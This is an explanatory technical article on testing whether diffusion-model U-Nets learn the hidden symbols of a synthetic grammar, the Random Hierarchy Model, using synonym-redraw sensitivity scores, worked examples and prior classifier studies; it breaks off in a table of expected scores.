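# Testing whether diffusion models learn hierarchical abstractions or surface statistics

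## Diffusion models and a grammar with known hidden structure

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, text or other data by removing noise. Researchers add known amounts of noise to training examples and train the network to estimate the originals. To generate something new, they start with pure noise and apply the network repeatedly until a clean image or sentence remains. The image generators Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models, as are some language models.

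Real data have parts within parts. A photograph of a leopard contains a head and paws, the head contains ears and eyes, and those break down into edges and spots. A network that removes noise well may have internal variables that represent these parts. It may instead rely on surface statistics, which are regularities among the visible pixels or words, such as which colours tend to appear side by side. A network can use these regularities without having a variable for "ear" or "head". The generated pictures can look much the same in either case, so researchers try to tell the two apart by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for a given input. The cleanest of these studies use artificial data, because the researchers defined the hidden parts themselves.

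### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process takes a clean example x(0) and corrupts it in T small steps. The index t is the noise level: at t = 0 the data are clean, and at t = T only noise is left. For continuous data such as pixel values, each step shrinks the current values a little and adds a little Gaussian noise. All the steps up to t collapse into one formula, which Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, write as

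x(t) = √α(t) · x(0) + √(1 − α(t)) · η

Here η is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables, and α(t) falls from 1 at the start to almost 0 at t = T.

Going backwards is harder, since one noisy picture could have come from many clean ones. The denoiser is the network that estimates the clean data from the noisy version. Its ideal output is the conditional expectation E[x(0)|x(t)], the average of all the clean examples that could have led to x(t), each weighted by its probability given x(t). This is because the denoiser is trained to minimize mean squared error, and this average has the smallest mean squared error of any function of the noisy input, as Mei (2025) notes in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*. If two clean pictures are equally likely, for example, choosing one of them gives a larger squared error, on average, than choosing the picture halfway between. At high noise levels,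 many clean pictures are plausible, so the ideal output is a blur.

A blur is a poor picture but a good direction to move in, which is why generation takes many small steps. The relevant direction is the score: the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data, or in plainer terms the change to x(t) that makes it more probable fastest. For Gaussian noise an exact identity links the score to the denoiser:

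score at x(t) = ( √α(t) · E[x(0)|x(t)] − x(t) ) / (1 − α(t))

If a network outputs one of the two, we can therefore calculate the other. Stable Diffusion's network outputs an estimate of the noise η, which is equivalent because the first formula converts between η and x(0). Each backward step moves the data a little along the score and usually adds a little fresh noise, and the next step starts from the result.

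Words are discrete, so text needs a different kind of noise. In uniform diffusion, each token has a small chance at every step of turning into a random symbol from the vocabulary. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for its experiments on artificial data. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) uses masked diffusion, which replaces tokens with blanks instead. By noise level t, a fraction t/T of the tokens is blank on average.

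The conditional expectation still applies to tokens. The usual encoding turns each token into a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of its symbol, and the average of such lists is a list of probabilities. So for tokens, E[x(0)|x(t)] gives the probability of each symbol at every position, given the whole noisy string. Text has no gradient to follow, so these probabilities replace the score in determining the odds for each backward step.

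### The U-Net

Most of the experiments here use a U-Net as the denoiser. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this convolutional network as the most common architecture in diffusion models. Its first half, the encoder, is a stack of blocks that each reduce the spatial size of their input and increase the number of channels, which are the values stored at each position. A picture becomes a small grid with a long list of numbers at every point. The second half, the decoder, reverses these changes to return to the original size.

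Skip connections carry the encoder's activations at each resolution directly to the decoder block of the same resolution. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, gives their purpose as preserving low-level spatial detail. At low noise, a denoiser has to return nearly the exact pixels or tokens it received, so its output must retain surface detail. Skip connections matter to the question of abstraction because they let this detail bypass the narrow middle of the network, so the deepest layers can discard it. But a network could still carry a full copy of its input to those layers.

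Favero and colleagues designed their U-Net to fit their data. Each encoder block merges each non-overlapping group of s neighbouring positions into one, so L blocks reduce a string of s^L tokens to a single position. Each layer has 8,192 channels, which is more than enough to hold a copy of the tokens. The reduction in positions therefore doesn't by itself show that the merged position holds anything more abstract than the tokens.

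### Two hypotheses about the activations

The dispute is older than diffusion models. Jo and Bengio (2017) studied it in image classifiers in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. They removed some spatial frequencies from photographs, leaving the objects recognisable to people, and tested networks trained on one version of the images on the other versions. Accuracy differed by up to 28% between versions, and increasing the depth from 92 layers to 200 barely helped. They concluded that such networks tend to rely on pixel statistics and do not learn higher-level concepts.

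For a denoiser, the two accounts predict different activations. If the network works from surface statistics, any visible change that alters those statistics should alter its activations, whether or not it changes the hidden structure. If the network has learned abstractions, some layer should give the same activations to two inputs that differ only in how the same hidden symbol was spelled out. This can't be true of every layer because the output, as noted above, has to depend on the spelling.

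Even a layer that ignores its input gives identical activations to different spellings, so the raw change in activations means little unless it is compared with the change between unrelated inputs, as the measure called relative sensitivity does. A network may also abstract only partially, with variables for small parts but none for large ones.

Photographs are hard to use for this test because nobody has a list of their hidden symbols. Jo and Bengio had to rely on the human eye to judge that their filtered images kept their content. Their filters also produced a kind of picture missing from the ordinary training set, so a drop in accuracy may reflect unfamiliar input as much as missing concepts. Training on all the versions together closed the gap, but they doubted that even these networks had learned the concepts.

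Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) had the same problem in *Beyond Surface Statistics* when they tested whether Stable Diffusion represents the depth of a scene and the outline of its main object. Generated images come with no true depth, so they estimated depth with one pretrained network, MiDaS, and object outlines with another, TRACER. They kept 617 of 1,000 generated images, after removing those that were sexual, violent or corrupted, those without depth, such as black-and-white comics, and those in which TRACER found no object. The depth and outline labels are usable, but they are other networks' estimates from pixels, and depth is only one property. A direct test of the second hypothesis would need every equivalent way of drawing a given ear, with everything else about the leopard held fixed. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure*, by Sclocchi and colleagues, describes access to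 the hidden variables of real data as an open challenge.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

The Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) removes this obstacle by generating artificial strings whose hidden structure is fully known. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model to study classifiers. The physicist Matthieu Wyart co-authored that paper and the later work that applies the model to diffusion, so much of what follows comes from one circle of researchers.

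The RHM is a simple context-free grammar, the kind of rule system linguists use to describe how a sentence breaks into phrases and phrases into words. Its hidden symbols, or latent variables, sit on a tree. The root is at level L, the visible tokens are at level 0, and each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. A production rule turns one symbol into a tuple of s symbols one level below. Every symbol has m such rules, all equally likely, and the m tuples it can generate are called synonyms. The rules are drawn at random once and stay the same for all the data.

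No tuple may belong to two different symbols. Each of the v symbols at a level needs m tuples of its own, and only v^s tuples are possible at the level below, so the parameters must satisfy m·v ≤ v^s. Because of this restriction, the hidden symbols behind any clean string can be recovered exactly. Each group of s tokens identifies one level-1 symbol, each group of s level-1 symbols identifies one level-2 symbol, and so on up to the root. It is therefore always possible to determine whether two clean strings share a hidden symbol.

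To generate a string, pick a root symbol at random, pick one of its m rules, and repeat for every symbol produced until level 0. The string has length d = s^L. Along the way the procedure makes 1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1) choices of rule, a sum that equals (d−1)/(s−1). Each choice has m options and the root has v, and because of the restriction on tuples no two sets of choices give the same string. The number of valid strings is therefore

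v · m^((d−1)/(s−1))

The number of valid strings grows exponentially with d, but they are usually a small fraction of the v^d possible strings. That fraction is f^((d−1)/(s−1)), where f = m/v^(s−1) is the share of tuples that the rules use. In the phase-transition paper, Sclocchi and colleagues ran experiments with v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 10, which give strings of 1,024 tokens. Only about one in 2^2046 of the possible strings is valid, but that still leaves 2^3074 valid strings, too many for any network to store.

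The RHM is a crude model of images or English. Real sentences have trees of varying shape, some phrases are far more common than others, and many phrases are ambiguous. It is unsettled whether a tree describes images well at all. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart mention work that breaks images down by spatial scale and finds a dependency graph that is not tree-like. A finding about the RHM shows what a denoiser can do when the data has a hierarchy of this regular form. That claim is narrower than one about photographs, but researchers can check it exactly.

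### A grammar with 24 valid strings

In a very small example with s = 2, L = 2, v = 3 and m = 2, each string has four tokens, with two hidden symbols at level 1 and one root at level 2. The rules at both levels are:

| Symbol | One spelling | The other spelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 21 |
| 2 | 20 | 02 |

The levels share the names 0, 1 and 2 only for convenience, and a 0 at level 1 is a different thing from a visible 0. In a proper RHM each level would also have rules of its own. The count comes to 3 · 2³ = 24 valid strings out of 3⁴ = 81. (With m = 3 the rules would use up all nine pairs and every one of the 81 strings would be valid, which would leave nothing to get wrong.)

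In the derivation below on the left, the root 0 becomes 01, then the hidden 0 becomes 01 and the hidden 1 becomes 12, which gives the string 0112. The derivation on the right changes one synonym by replacing the first hidden 0's spelling with its other one.

```
level 2          0                    0
               /   \                /   \
level 1       0     1              0     1
             / \   / \            / \   / \
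level 0     0   1 1   2          1   0 1   2
```

Changing the visible string from 0112 to 1012 alters half of its tokens but leaves the hidden structure unchanged. Other edits to the same string have very different effects.

| String | Tokens that differ from 0112 | Level-1 symbols | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0112 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1012 | 2 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1201 | 4 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0212 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
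| 0110 | 1 | 0, 0 | none |

Visible distance and hidden distance from 0112 rank the other strings in nearly opposite orders. Changing one token of 0112 to get 0212 alters the first level-1 symbol and the root. Changing all four to get 1201 keeps the root, because 1201 uses the root's other spelling. A layer that had abstracted the level-1 symbols would give 0112 and 1012 the same activations and would separate both from the rest of the table. A layer that held only the root would give 1201 the same activations as well. If the activations followed the overlap between visible tokens, 0212 would be closer to 0112 than 1012 is.

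The string in the last row, 0110, follows the local rules but is still invalid. Its pairs, 01 and 10, are both legitimate spellings of 0, but no root symbol generates the pair 00. Of the 81 strings, 36 consist of two legitimate pairs, and 12 of those break the top-level rule. A generator that had learned only the table of pairs would produce strings made of legitimate pairs, but a third of those strings would be invalid.

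The 24 strings of this grammar are good for illustration but would make a poor experiment, because the two spellings of each symbol are the same tokens in reverse order. A layer that only adds up the tokens in each pair would therefore be invariant to synonyms. Random rules seldom allow this, since only 6 of the 7,560 ways to assign two pairs to each of three symbols have that property. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that in general no single linear step can make synonyms look alike.

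### Exact denoising and the problem of learning it

If the rules are known, belief propagation can compute the ideal denoiser for RHM data without a neural network. This algorithm passes probabilities along the branches of a tree. For example, blanking out the first token of 0112 gives the noisy string ?112.

The calculation first passes probabilities up the tree, from the tokens to the root. The blank could be any of the three symbols, with probability 1/3 each, while the other tokens are certain. The pair ?1 could be 01, which spells 0; 21, which spells 1; or 11, which spells nothing. The first level-1 symbol is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second pair, 12, spells 1, so the hidden pair below the root is 01 or 11. Only 01 is a valid spelling, so the root is 0.

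Information then passes back down from the root. The root must have generated 01, so the first level-1 symbol was 0, its visible pair was 01, and the blank was a 0 with probability 1. The pair alone gave no basis for choosing between 0 and 2. The other half of the string settled the choice, but only through its hidden symbol, so replacing 12 with 21 would not change the answer.

Blanking out one more token gives ??12, which no longer determines the original string. Four valid strings fit (0112, 0212, 1012 and 2012), and the exact denoiser assigns the first token a probability of 1/2 for 0 and 1/4 each for 1 and 2. These three probabilities are E[x(0)|x(t)] at that position.

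In the general procedure, each visible position likewise starts with the probabilities of its clean value given its own noisy value alone, whether the noise consists of blanks, random replacements or Gaussian numbers. Each hidden node then combines the messages from its s children by summing, for each of its own symbols, the product of the children's probabilities over that symbol's rules. Once these upward messages reach the root, a downward sweep gives each node a second message that summarises the rest of the tree. The product of the upward and downward messages, rescaled to sum to 1, is the exact probability of each symbol at that node given the entire noisy string. It is exact because a tree has no loops, so no evidence is counted twice. The procedure also takes little computation. For the 1,024-token strings above, the upward sweep sums about 262,000 terms (1,023 hidden nodes with 256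 rules each), whereas a direct average would run over 2^3074 strings.

In the small grammar, we can measure how much the hidden symbols help predict a single missing token. A guess with no context is right a third of the time, and knowing the other token in the pair raises that to a half. Belief propagation reaches three quarters, the highest accuracy possible. The most local surface statistics therefore account for a substantial part of the improvement, and a denoiser that learned only those would look partly competent. A score of three quarters would not prove abstraction in a grammar this small, because a lookup table of its 24 strings would score the same.

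A U-Net looks well suited to this computation. Sclocchi and colleagues remark in the phase-transition paper that the encoder resembles the upward sweep and the decoder resembles the downward one, with skip connections delivering the upward messages that the downward sweep needs. Mei proved that, for a class of hierarchical data, U-Nets of moderate size can approximate belief propagation, and that the number of examples needed by the best-fitting U-Net grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data.

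The theorem does not strictly apply to the RHM, because Mei assumes that the children of a node are independent given their parent and that every combination of parent and child has nonzero probability. Both assumptions fail in the grammar above, where a hidden 0 whose first child is 0 must have 1 as its second child, and a hidden 0 can never have 2 as a child. More important for a trained network, the guarantee concerns the U-Net with the lowest possible training error, and does not establish whether gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, would find that network. Belief propagation also starts with the grammar's rules, while a network in training gets only strings and has to infer whatever it needs from them.

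Cagnetta and colleagues showed how wide that gap can be, though for classifiers rather than denoisers. They trained convolutional networks whose layers matched the tree of the RHM to predict the root symbol from the visible string, and the networks learned to do so from a small fraction of the possible data. Then they built a version of the grammar in which every tuple, at every position and level, occurs equally often under every root symbol. The hierarchy was intact and the architecture still matched it, but a single tuple was no longer correlated with the root. The networks did little better than random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly with vocabularies of more than two symbols. Deep networks also failed on the ordinary grammar when trained in the lazy regime, in which the internal features hardly change from their random starting values.

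## How the invariance test works

A network can denoise RHM strings well without representing their hidden symbols, as the lookup table of 24 strings would. The invariance test therefore examines activations instead of outputs. It changes how a string is spelled but keeps its hidden symbols, then measures how much the activations change. Favero and colleagues ran this test on a diffusion model's U-Net, using a variant of a measure that Cagnetta and colleagues devised for classifiers.

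### The procedure

The test uses an operation called the synonym redraw, written R_ℓ, which keeps the symbols at level ℓ of the tree and above and resamples the rule choices below them. R_1 keeps the level-1 symbols and resamples the visible tokens that each one produces. R_2 keeps only the symbols at level 2 and above, so both the level-1 symbols and the tokens can change.

In the 24-string grammar, the string 0112 has the level-1 symbols 0 and 1. R_1 turns it into 0112, 1012, 0121 or 1021, with equal probability. R_2 keeps only the root, so it can produce any of the eight strings whose root is 0, including 1201.

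For a given layer k and level ℓ, the test goes as follows:

1. Draw a string x from the grammar and keep a record of its tree.
2. Apply R_ℓ to get a second string, R_ℓ x.
3. Run both strings through the network and record a_k(x) and a_k(R_ℓ x), the lists of numbers at layer k.
4. Subtract one list from the other, square the differences and add them up.
5. Repeat this for many strings and take the average.
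6. Compute the same average for pairs of unrelated strings, x and y, and divide the first average by the second.

The result is the relative sensitivity of layer k to redraws at level ℓ:

S_{k,ℓ} = E‖a_k(x) − a_k(R_ℓ x)‖² / E‖a_k(x) − a_k(y)‖²

A score of 0 means that respelling the string doesn't change the layer's activations. A score of 1 means that respelling changes them as much, on average, as swapping in an unrelated string. Because the score is a ratio, multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten doesn't change it. The score is undefined for a layer whose activations don't depend on its input, since both averages are zero. Favero and colleagues apply the formula to pre-activations, which are a layer's values before its nonlinear function acts on them.

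### The score as a share of variance

If R_ℓ draws everything below level ℓ afresh, the score has a simple statistical meaning. Write H for the full list of level-ℓ symbols in x. Once H is fixed, x and R_ℓ x are two independent draws from the same distribution, namely all the ways of spelling out H. The mean squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity is twice its variance. (For a list of activations, the variance is the sum of the variances of the individual units.) The numerator is therefore

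E‖a_k(x) − a_k(R_ℓ x)‖² = 2 · E[Var(a_k | H)]

The denominator compares two unrelated strings, so it equals 2 · Var(a_k). The total variance splits into the variance that remains when H is fixed and the variance that comes from changes in H:

Var(a_k) = E[Var(a_k | H)] + Var(E[a_k | H])

Dividing the numerator by the denominator then gives

S_{k,ℓ} = 1 − Var(E[a_k | H]) / Var(a_k)

The fraction on the right is the share of the layer's variance that the level-ℓ symbols explain. A score of 0.2, for example, means that the symbols explain 80% of the variance and the details of spelling explain the rest.

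The score also cannot fall as ℓ rises. No tuple belongs to two symbols, so the symbols at one level determine all the symbols above them and explain everything that those higher symbols explain. If a layer's output doesn't change under a complete redraw from the root, it must also stay the same under the respelling of a single small part.

A score of 0 at level 1 doesn't mean that the layer holds the level-1 symbols, because a layer that holds only the root also scores 0 there. Only the scores at higher levels distinguish the two cases.

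A layer with a low score can still hold the details of spelling. The score is an average over the layer's units, each weighted by its variance, so a faint signal hardly counts. Suppose a layer holds a code for the root and a copy of one token at a tenth of the strength. The copy contributes 1/101 of the variance. If the copy alone would score 3/4, the whole layer scores about 0.007, yet a linear probe (a simple predictor fitted to the activations) could still recover the token perfectly.

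Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the mutual information between a layer and the input is ill-defined when the activations are a deterministic function of the input, as they are in most trained networks. Sensitivity remains well defined because it depends on distances. It shows which differences dominate a layer, but a later layer may still use the small ones.

### Worked scores in the 24-string grammar

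The 24-string grammar is small enough for us to calculate scores by hand. Suppose a layer has three units and represents a single symbol with a one-hot code, so exactly one unit is on. The squared distance between two codes is 0 if the symbols match and 2 if they differ. The score is therefore the probability that the redraw changes the symbol, divided by the probability that the symbol differs between two unrelated strings. The second probability is always 2/3 in this grammar, because all three symbols are equally common at every position and level.

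| What the layer encodes | S_1 | S_2 |
|---|---|---|
| The root | 0 | 0 |
| The left level-1 symbol | 0 | 3/4 |
| The left token | 3/4 | 15/16 |

Neither redraw changes the root, which explains the first row. By definition, R_1 leaves the left level-1 symbol unchanged. Under R_2, a root of 0 can become 01 or 10, so the left symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two independent draws differ half the time, and 1/2 divided by 2/3 is 3/4. The same calculation one level down gives the token's score under R_1.

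To compute the token's score under R_2, we again start from root 0. The left level-1 symbol is 0 or 1, so its first token is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4. Two draws agree with probability 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8. They differ with probability 5/8, which makes the score 15/16.

A plain copy of the input scores 3/4 at level 1, although it contains no abstraction. Each hidden symbol in this grammar uses only two of the three tokens, so two spellings of the same symbol have slightly more in common than two unrelated pairs. Surface similarity alone would therefore produce scores a little below 1.

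### Three choices in the redraw

These calculations assume that the redraw starts afresh below level ℓ and that the strings contain no noise. Favero and colleagues define R_ℓ as resetting all the choices of production rule that emanate from level ℓ, which they call equivalent to substituting a synonym for every tuple one level below. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), repeats the definition in nearly the same words. Neither text specifies three details that affect the numbers: what happens to the rule choices further down, whether a symbol can get its old spelling back, and how much noise the input contains.

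The rule choices further down matter only from level 2 up. When R_2 replaces a level-1 symbol, the old spelling no longer applies, so the new symbol needs its own. The programmer can draw one at random, or number each symbol's spellings and keep the old number, so that a symbol using its first spelling is replaced by another using its first spelling. If the numbers are kept, the score becomes one minus the share of variance that the level-ℓ symbols and the retained numbers explain together. This score is never higher than the score for a full redraw. For example, the left token's S_2 drops from 15/16 to 3/4.

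Keeping the spelling numbers can also let a surface feature pass the test at a high level. Suppose a unit is on when the left pair is 01, 12 or 20, the first spellings in the grammar's table, and off when it is one of the reversed pairs. This unit responds only to the order of the two tokens, not to what they spell. It scores 1 under R_1, as it should. But if R_2 keeps the spelling numbers, the unit never changes, and S_2 is 0. A full redraw rules out a score that falls from one level to the next, so a falling score would be a sign that the redraw kept the numbers.

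Cagnetta and colleagues specify that their operator replaces each tuple with one of its other m − 1 synonyms, so every tuple changes. For a layer that responds to each tuple separately, this multiplies the level-1 score by m/(m−1). When m is 8, the score rises by a seventh, which hardly matters. When m is 2, the score doubles, and the left token in the small grammar reaches 3/2. The score can then exceed 1, so it is no longer a share of variance.

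When m = 2, forcing every pair to change its spelling can even hide sensitivity. For example, a unit might be on if both pairs in the string use their first spelling or both use their second. Respelling both pairs leaves this unit unchanged, so it scores 0. If each pair instead has an even chance of keeping its spelling, the same unit scores 1. With more synonyms, forced changes are less likely to hide sensitivity in this way.

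Noise makes the largest difference. A denoiser is trained on corrupted strings, but the definition applies R_ℓ to a data sample x without giving a value of t. Suppose the tester replaces the left token with a random symbol with probability 1/2. If the two versions of the string receive independent noise, the token's S_1 rises from 3/4 to 15/16, because the noise adds variance that the hidden symbols don't explain. If both versions receive the same noise and only the unrelated strings receive different noise, S_1 falls to 3/8, because the two versions share their corrupted tokens. With shared noise, every layer would look invariant close to t = T, where the input is almost pure noise.

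Even a perfect denoiser is sensitive to spelling when its input is noisy. If the first token is blanked, 01 becomes ?1, which could come from the hidden symbol 0 or 1, while its synonym 10 becomes ?0, which could come from 0 or 2. A layer that held the exact probabilities of the hidden symbol given that pair would have to distinguish ?1 from ?0, and its S_1 would be 3/4, the same as for a copied token. A high score on noisy strings therefore doesn't rule out abstraction. The score is easier to interpret on clean strings, where a layer that represents the hidden symbols exactly can reach 0, but these are also the easiest inputs a denoiser receives.

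### A false positive and the controls it calls for

Even with a full redraw and clean strings, the small grammar can produce a misleading score of 0. Its synonyms are reversals of each other, so three units that count the 0s, 1s and 2s in the left pair score 0 at level 1. They score 3/4 at level 2, the same as a genuine code for the left level-1 symbol.

A network could have such units without learning anything about the rules. We can expose the coincidence by changing the grammar so that 0 is spelled 01 or 22, 1 is spelled 12 or 00, and 2 is spelled 20 or 11. The same counting units now score 9/10 at level 1. A network that had learned which pairs belong together would score 0 again after training on the new rules.

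The first control is to draw the rules at random, as the RHM does, and repeat the test on several grammars, because a single random grammar, particularly a small one, can still contain a convenient pattern.

The number of synonyms also matters, because a linear unit can ignore synonyms when there are few of them. Cagnetta and colleagues count the conditions it must meet. The unit has v·s weights for each tuple, and invariance imposes v·(m−1) equations on them, which in general it can satisfy only if m ≤ s + 1. The altered grammar is within this limit, since m and s are both 2. For example, a unit that adds 1 if the first token is 0, and another 1 if the second token is 2, gives a total of 1 for every spelling of the hidden symbols 0 and 1, and 0 for both spellings of 2, so it is perfectly invariant without being constant. With pairs of tokens, a grammar needs at least four synonyms per symbol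 before invariance is good evidence of a nonlinear computation.

Untrained networks provide a baseline. A random linear layer preserves squared distances on average, up to a common factor, so its output should score about the same as its input. For an RHM with v = m = 8 and s = 2, a free redraw at level 1 leaves about 22% of the tokens unchanged, averaged over random rules, while two unrelated strings agree at 12.5% of positions. A copy of the input would therefore score 8/9. Deeper layers with nonlinear functions may start at a different score, so a trained network should be compared with the same architecture before training. The architecture alone may produce a low score, so the evidence of learning is a drop from that baseline.

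Finally, the test should use strings that were not in the network's training data. A lookup table that stored the root of each of the 24 strings would score 0 at both levels without containing any general rule. Held-out strings prevent a network from passing by memorization, provided the grammar is large enough for the redrawn strings to be new too.

Cagnetta and colleagues took most of these precautions in their study of classifiers. They measured sensitivity on up to 1,000 strings outside the training set and averaged the results over ten runs, each with a new random grammar and new initial weights. Their curves begin at training sets too small to learn from, which serve as a baseline much as an untrained network would. The balanced grammar on which their classifiers failed allows a stricter check. If sensitivity fell there too, the fall would not be evidence that the network had learned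 the task.

### Earlier tests on classifiers

In those classifier experiments, the root symbol was the class label, with n_c possible values. Cagnetta and colleagues first measured how sensitive the second layer was to level-1 synonyms as the training set grew. They chose the second layer because the first applies only one linear step before its nonlinearity. In every grammar, sensitivity stayed high for small training sets, then fell steeply. The training set size at which it fell varied with the grammar, but the curves coincided when they divided the number of training strings by n_c · m^L. The same quantity predicts how many training strings a deep network needs to classify accurately.

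For one grammar, with L = 3, s = 2 and n_c = m = v = 8, the formula gives 4,096 strings, out of about 16.8 million that the grammar can generate. The networks became invariant after training on this tiny fraction of the possible data, so memorizing individual strings could not explain the invariance.

They also tested every layer of this network at every level. Invariance to level-ℓ redraws appeared from layer ℓ + 1 onwards, as it would if the network replaced tuples with their hidden symbols one level at a time. The network became invariant to redraws at all levels at about the same training-set size, whereas Favero and colleagues found that the U-Net became invariant to one level after another as the data increased. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks (2023)*, a thesis that includes the classifier work, presents the synonym result as part of a wider argument that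 deep networks cope with high-dimensional data by learning invariant representations.

The correct label depends only on the root, so a network that classifies perfectly has to become invariant to the spelling somewhere before its output, and the test shows where. A denoiser has to return the tokens themselves, so its task never requires any layer to discard them. Finding an invariant layer is therefore more informative in a denoiser than in a classifier.

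Tests of this type on photographs used smooth deformations instead of synonyms. A smooth deformation, or diffeomorphism, shifts the parts of an image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, and usually leaves the object recognisable. Petrini and colleagues had compared common architectures on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that networks less sensitive to deformations made fewer errors. Sensitivity also decreased as the training set grew. They measured sensitivity by dividing the effect of a deformation by the effect of white noise on the same network, whereas the synonym test divides by the difference between unrelated inputs. Their ratio shows whether a network tolerates deformations better than random disturbances, but it does not give a share of variance.

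The correlation on CIFAR10 did not explain why networks that tolerate deformations better are also more accurate. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, looked for the reason using a grammar that permits both kinds of change. Their Sparse Random Hierarchy Model adds an empty symbol to every level. Each informative symbol sits at a random place in a small block with s_0 empty symbols, and an empty symbol generates only empty symbols below it. A string has (s(s_0 + 1))^L positions, of which only s^L carry information. Moving an informative symbol within its block changes the visible string but not the label, much as a face is still a face if its eyes are slightly farther apart.

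The test measures how sensitive the same networks are to replacing visible tuples with synonyms while keeping every symbol's position, and to moving the symbols while keeping their identity. Both sensitivities fell at the training-set size at which the network learned the task. This held for fully connected networks, simple convolutional networks and the standard image architectures VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet. The proposed explanation is that all the synonymous and shifted versions of one hidden symbol have the same correlation with the label, so a network that groups them by this correlation acquires both invariances together.

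Empty space increases the number of training strings needed to learn the grammar, by an amount that depends on the architecture. With s_0 empty symbols per informative one and L levels, the number grows by a factor of about (s_0 + 1)^L in networks with separate weights for each position, and about (s_0 + 1)² in convolutional networks, which reuse their weights across positions. For s_0 = 1 and L = 3, these factors are about eight and four. Tomasini and Wyart have an argument for the first factor but regard the second as unexplained.

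Their model reproduces the correlation seen on CIFAR10 and predicts that accurate image classifiers are also insensitive to synonyms. They could not test this on photographs because nobody had a way to exchange the parts of a real image at a chosen scale. They suggested that diffusion models might provide one, since the amount of noise added before denoising appears to control the scale at which an image's composition changes.

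## What the test finds in a trained U-Net

Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on RHM strings, using training sets of many sizes. For each model, they checked which of the grammar's rules its generated strings obeyed and ran the synonym test on every block of its U-Net. With more training data, the generated strings obeyed rules at higher levels, and the deep encoder layers stopped responding to synonyms at higher levels. The two changes progressed together, one level apart.

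### The grammar, the network and the training

The main grammar has L = 5, s = 2, v = 16 and m = 3. Its strings are 32 tokens long, and about 10^16 of them are valid. The paper doesn't name the grammar behind its sensitivity plots, but the U-Net in them has five encoder blocks and five decoder blocks, which implies L = 5. Separate runs on how much more data is needed as m grows used 9-token strings with L = 2, s = 3, v = 24 and various values of m.

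The models use uniform noise with 1,000 noise levels. Each encoder block is a single convolutional layer followed by a nonlinear function. The layer's filter covers one group of s positions at a time. In the main grammar, the encoder reduces 32 positions to 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, and the decoder expands them again.

The network is wide enough to memorize its training set. Very wide networks can also end up in the lazy regime, in which the classifiers of Cagnetta and colleagues failed. To avoid the lazy regime, Favero and colleagues set the initial weights using maximal-update parameterization, which keeps the internal features changing at any width.

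A model that copied its training strings would obey every rule without having learned any, so the researchers stopped training when the loss on separate validation strings levelled off or began to rise, and checked that the models were not simply copying. Favero's thesis reports that without early stopping, such U-Nets learn only the lowest rules before they start to copy when the training set is of moderate size, but learn the whole grammar first when it is larger.

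### Lower rules come first

Favero and colleagues generated 1,024 strings from each model and calculated the level-ℓ accuracy A_ℓ, the share of strings that obey the rules for how level-ℓ symbols produce tuples one level below. A_1 concerns pairs of tokens, while A_5 depends on whether the two halves of the string fit together under one root.

As the training set grew, A_2 rose first, followed by A_3, A_4 and A_5. Models trained on intermediate amounts of data produced strings whose small parts were valid but did not belong together, such as 0110 in the 24-string grammar. The number of training strings required grows roughly as m^(ℓ+1), so each further level requires about three times as much data here. The order was the same when the researchers drew fresh strings for every training step instead of reusing a fixed set.

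The scoring partly explains this order. Testing the root's rule requires identifying the two level-4 symbols, and that normally requires every pair beneath them to be valid. Accuracy at a higher level can therefore hardly exceed accuracy at a lower one. But all the accuracies could have risen together, so the finding is the gap between them.

Chance also affects the result at the top level. Of the 256 possible pairs of level-4 symbols, 48 are valid, so a model that was correct up to level 4 but combined halves at random would still get A_5 right about 19% of the time.

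Correlations between tokens show a similar pattern, and measuring them requires no parsing. Favero and colleagues generated a million strings from each of 11 models, trained on between 128 and 131,072 strings, and measured how strongly tokens at different distances were correlated. In models trained on little data, only nearby tokens were correlated. Longer-range correlations appeared as the training set grew, and at about 100,000 strings they matched the theoretical prediction for the grammar. Tokens in opposite halves of a string are related only through the root, so their correlation depends on the top rule. But correlations between pairs of tokens are surface statistics, and a model could reproduce them without any hidden variables.

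At low levels, a model could have got its accuracy from a table of valid blocks. The grammar allows 432 blocks of four tokens and about 35,000 blocks of eight, few enough for a large training set to contain most of them. It also allows about 230 million blocks of 16, and a training set of 131,072 strings can contain at most 0.1% of these. A model could still score well by generating only the 16-token halves it had memorized, since A_ℓ measures whether strings are valid, not how varied they are. The synonym test is harder to pass this way, because a redraw at level 4 almost always produces halves that are not in the training set.

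### Sensitivity in the encoder

The test gives each of the ten blocks five scores, one for each level of redraw. For comparison, the table below gives approximate expected scores for an ideal layer, which holds a one-hot code for one kind of symbol at each position. These scores are for the main grammar, averaged over random rules, and assume clean strings and a full redraw.

| What the layer holds | S_1 | S_2 | S_3 | S_4 | S_5 |
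|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Level-1 symbols | 0 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Level-2 symbols | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Level-3 symbols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Level-4 symbols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

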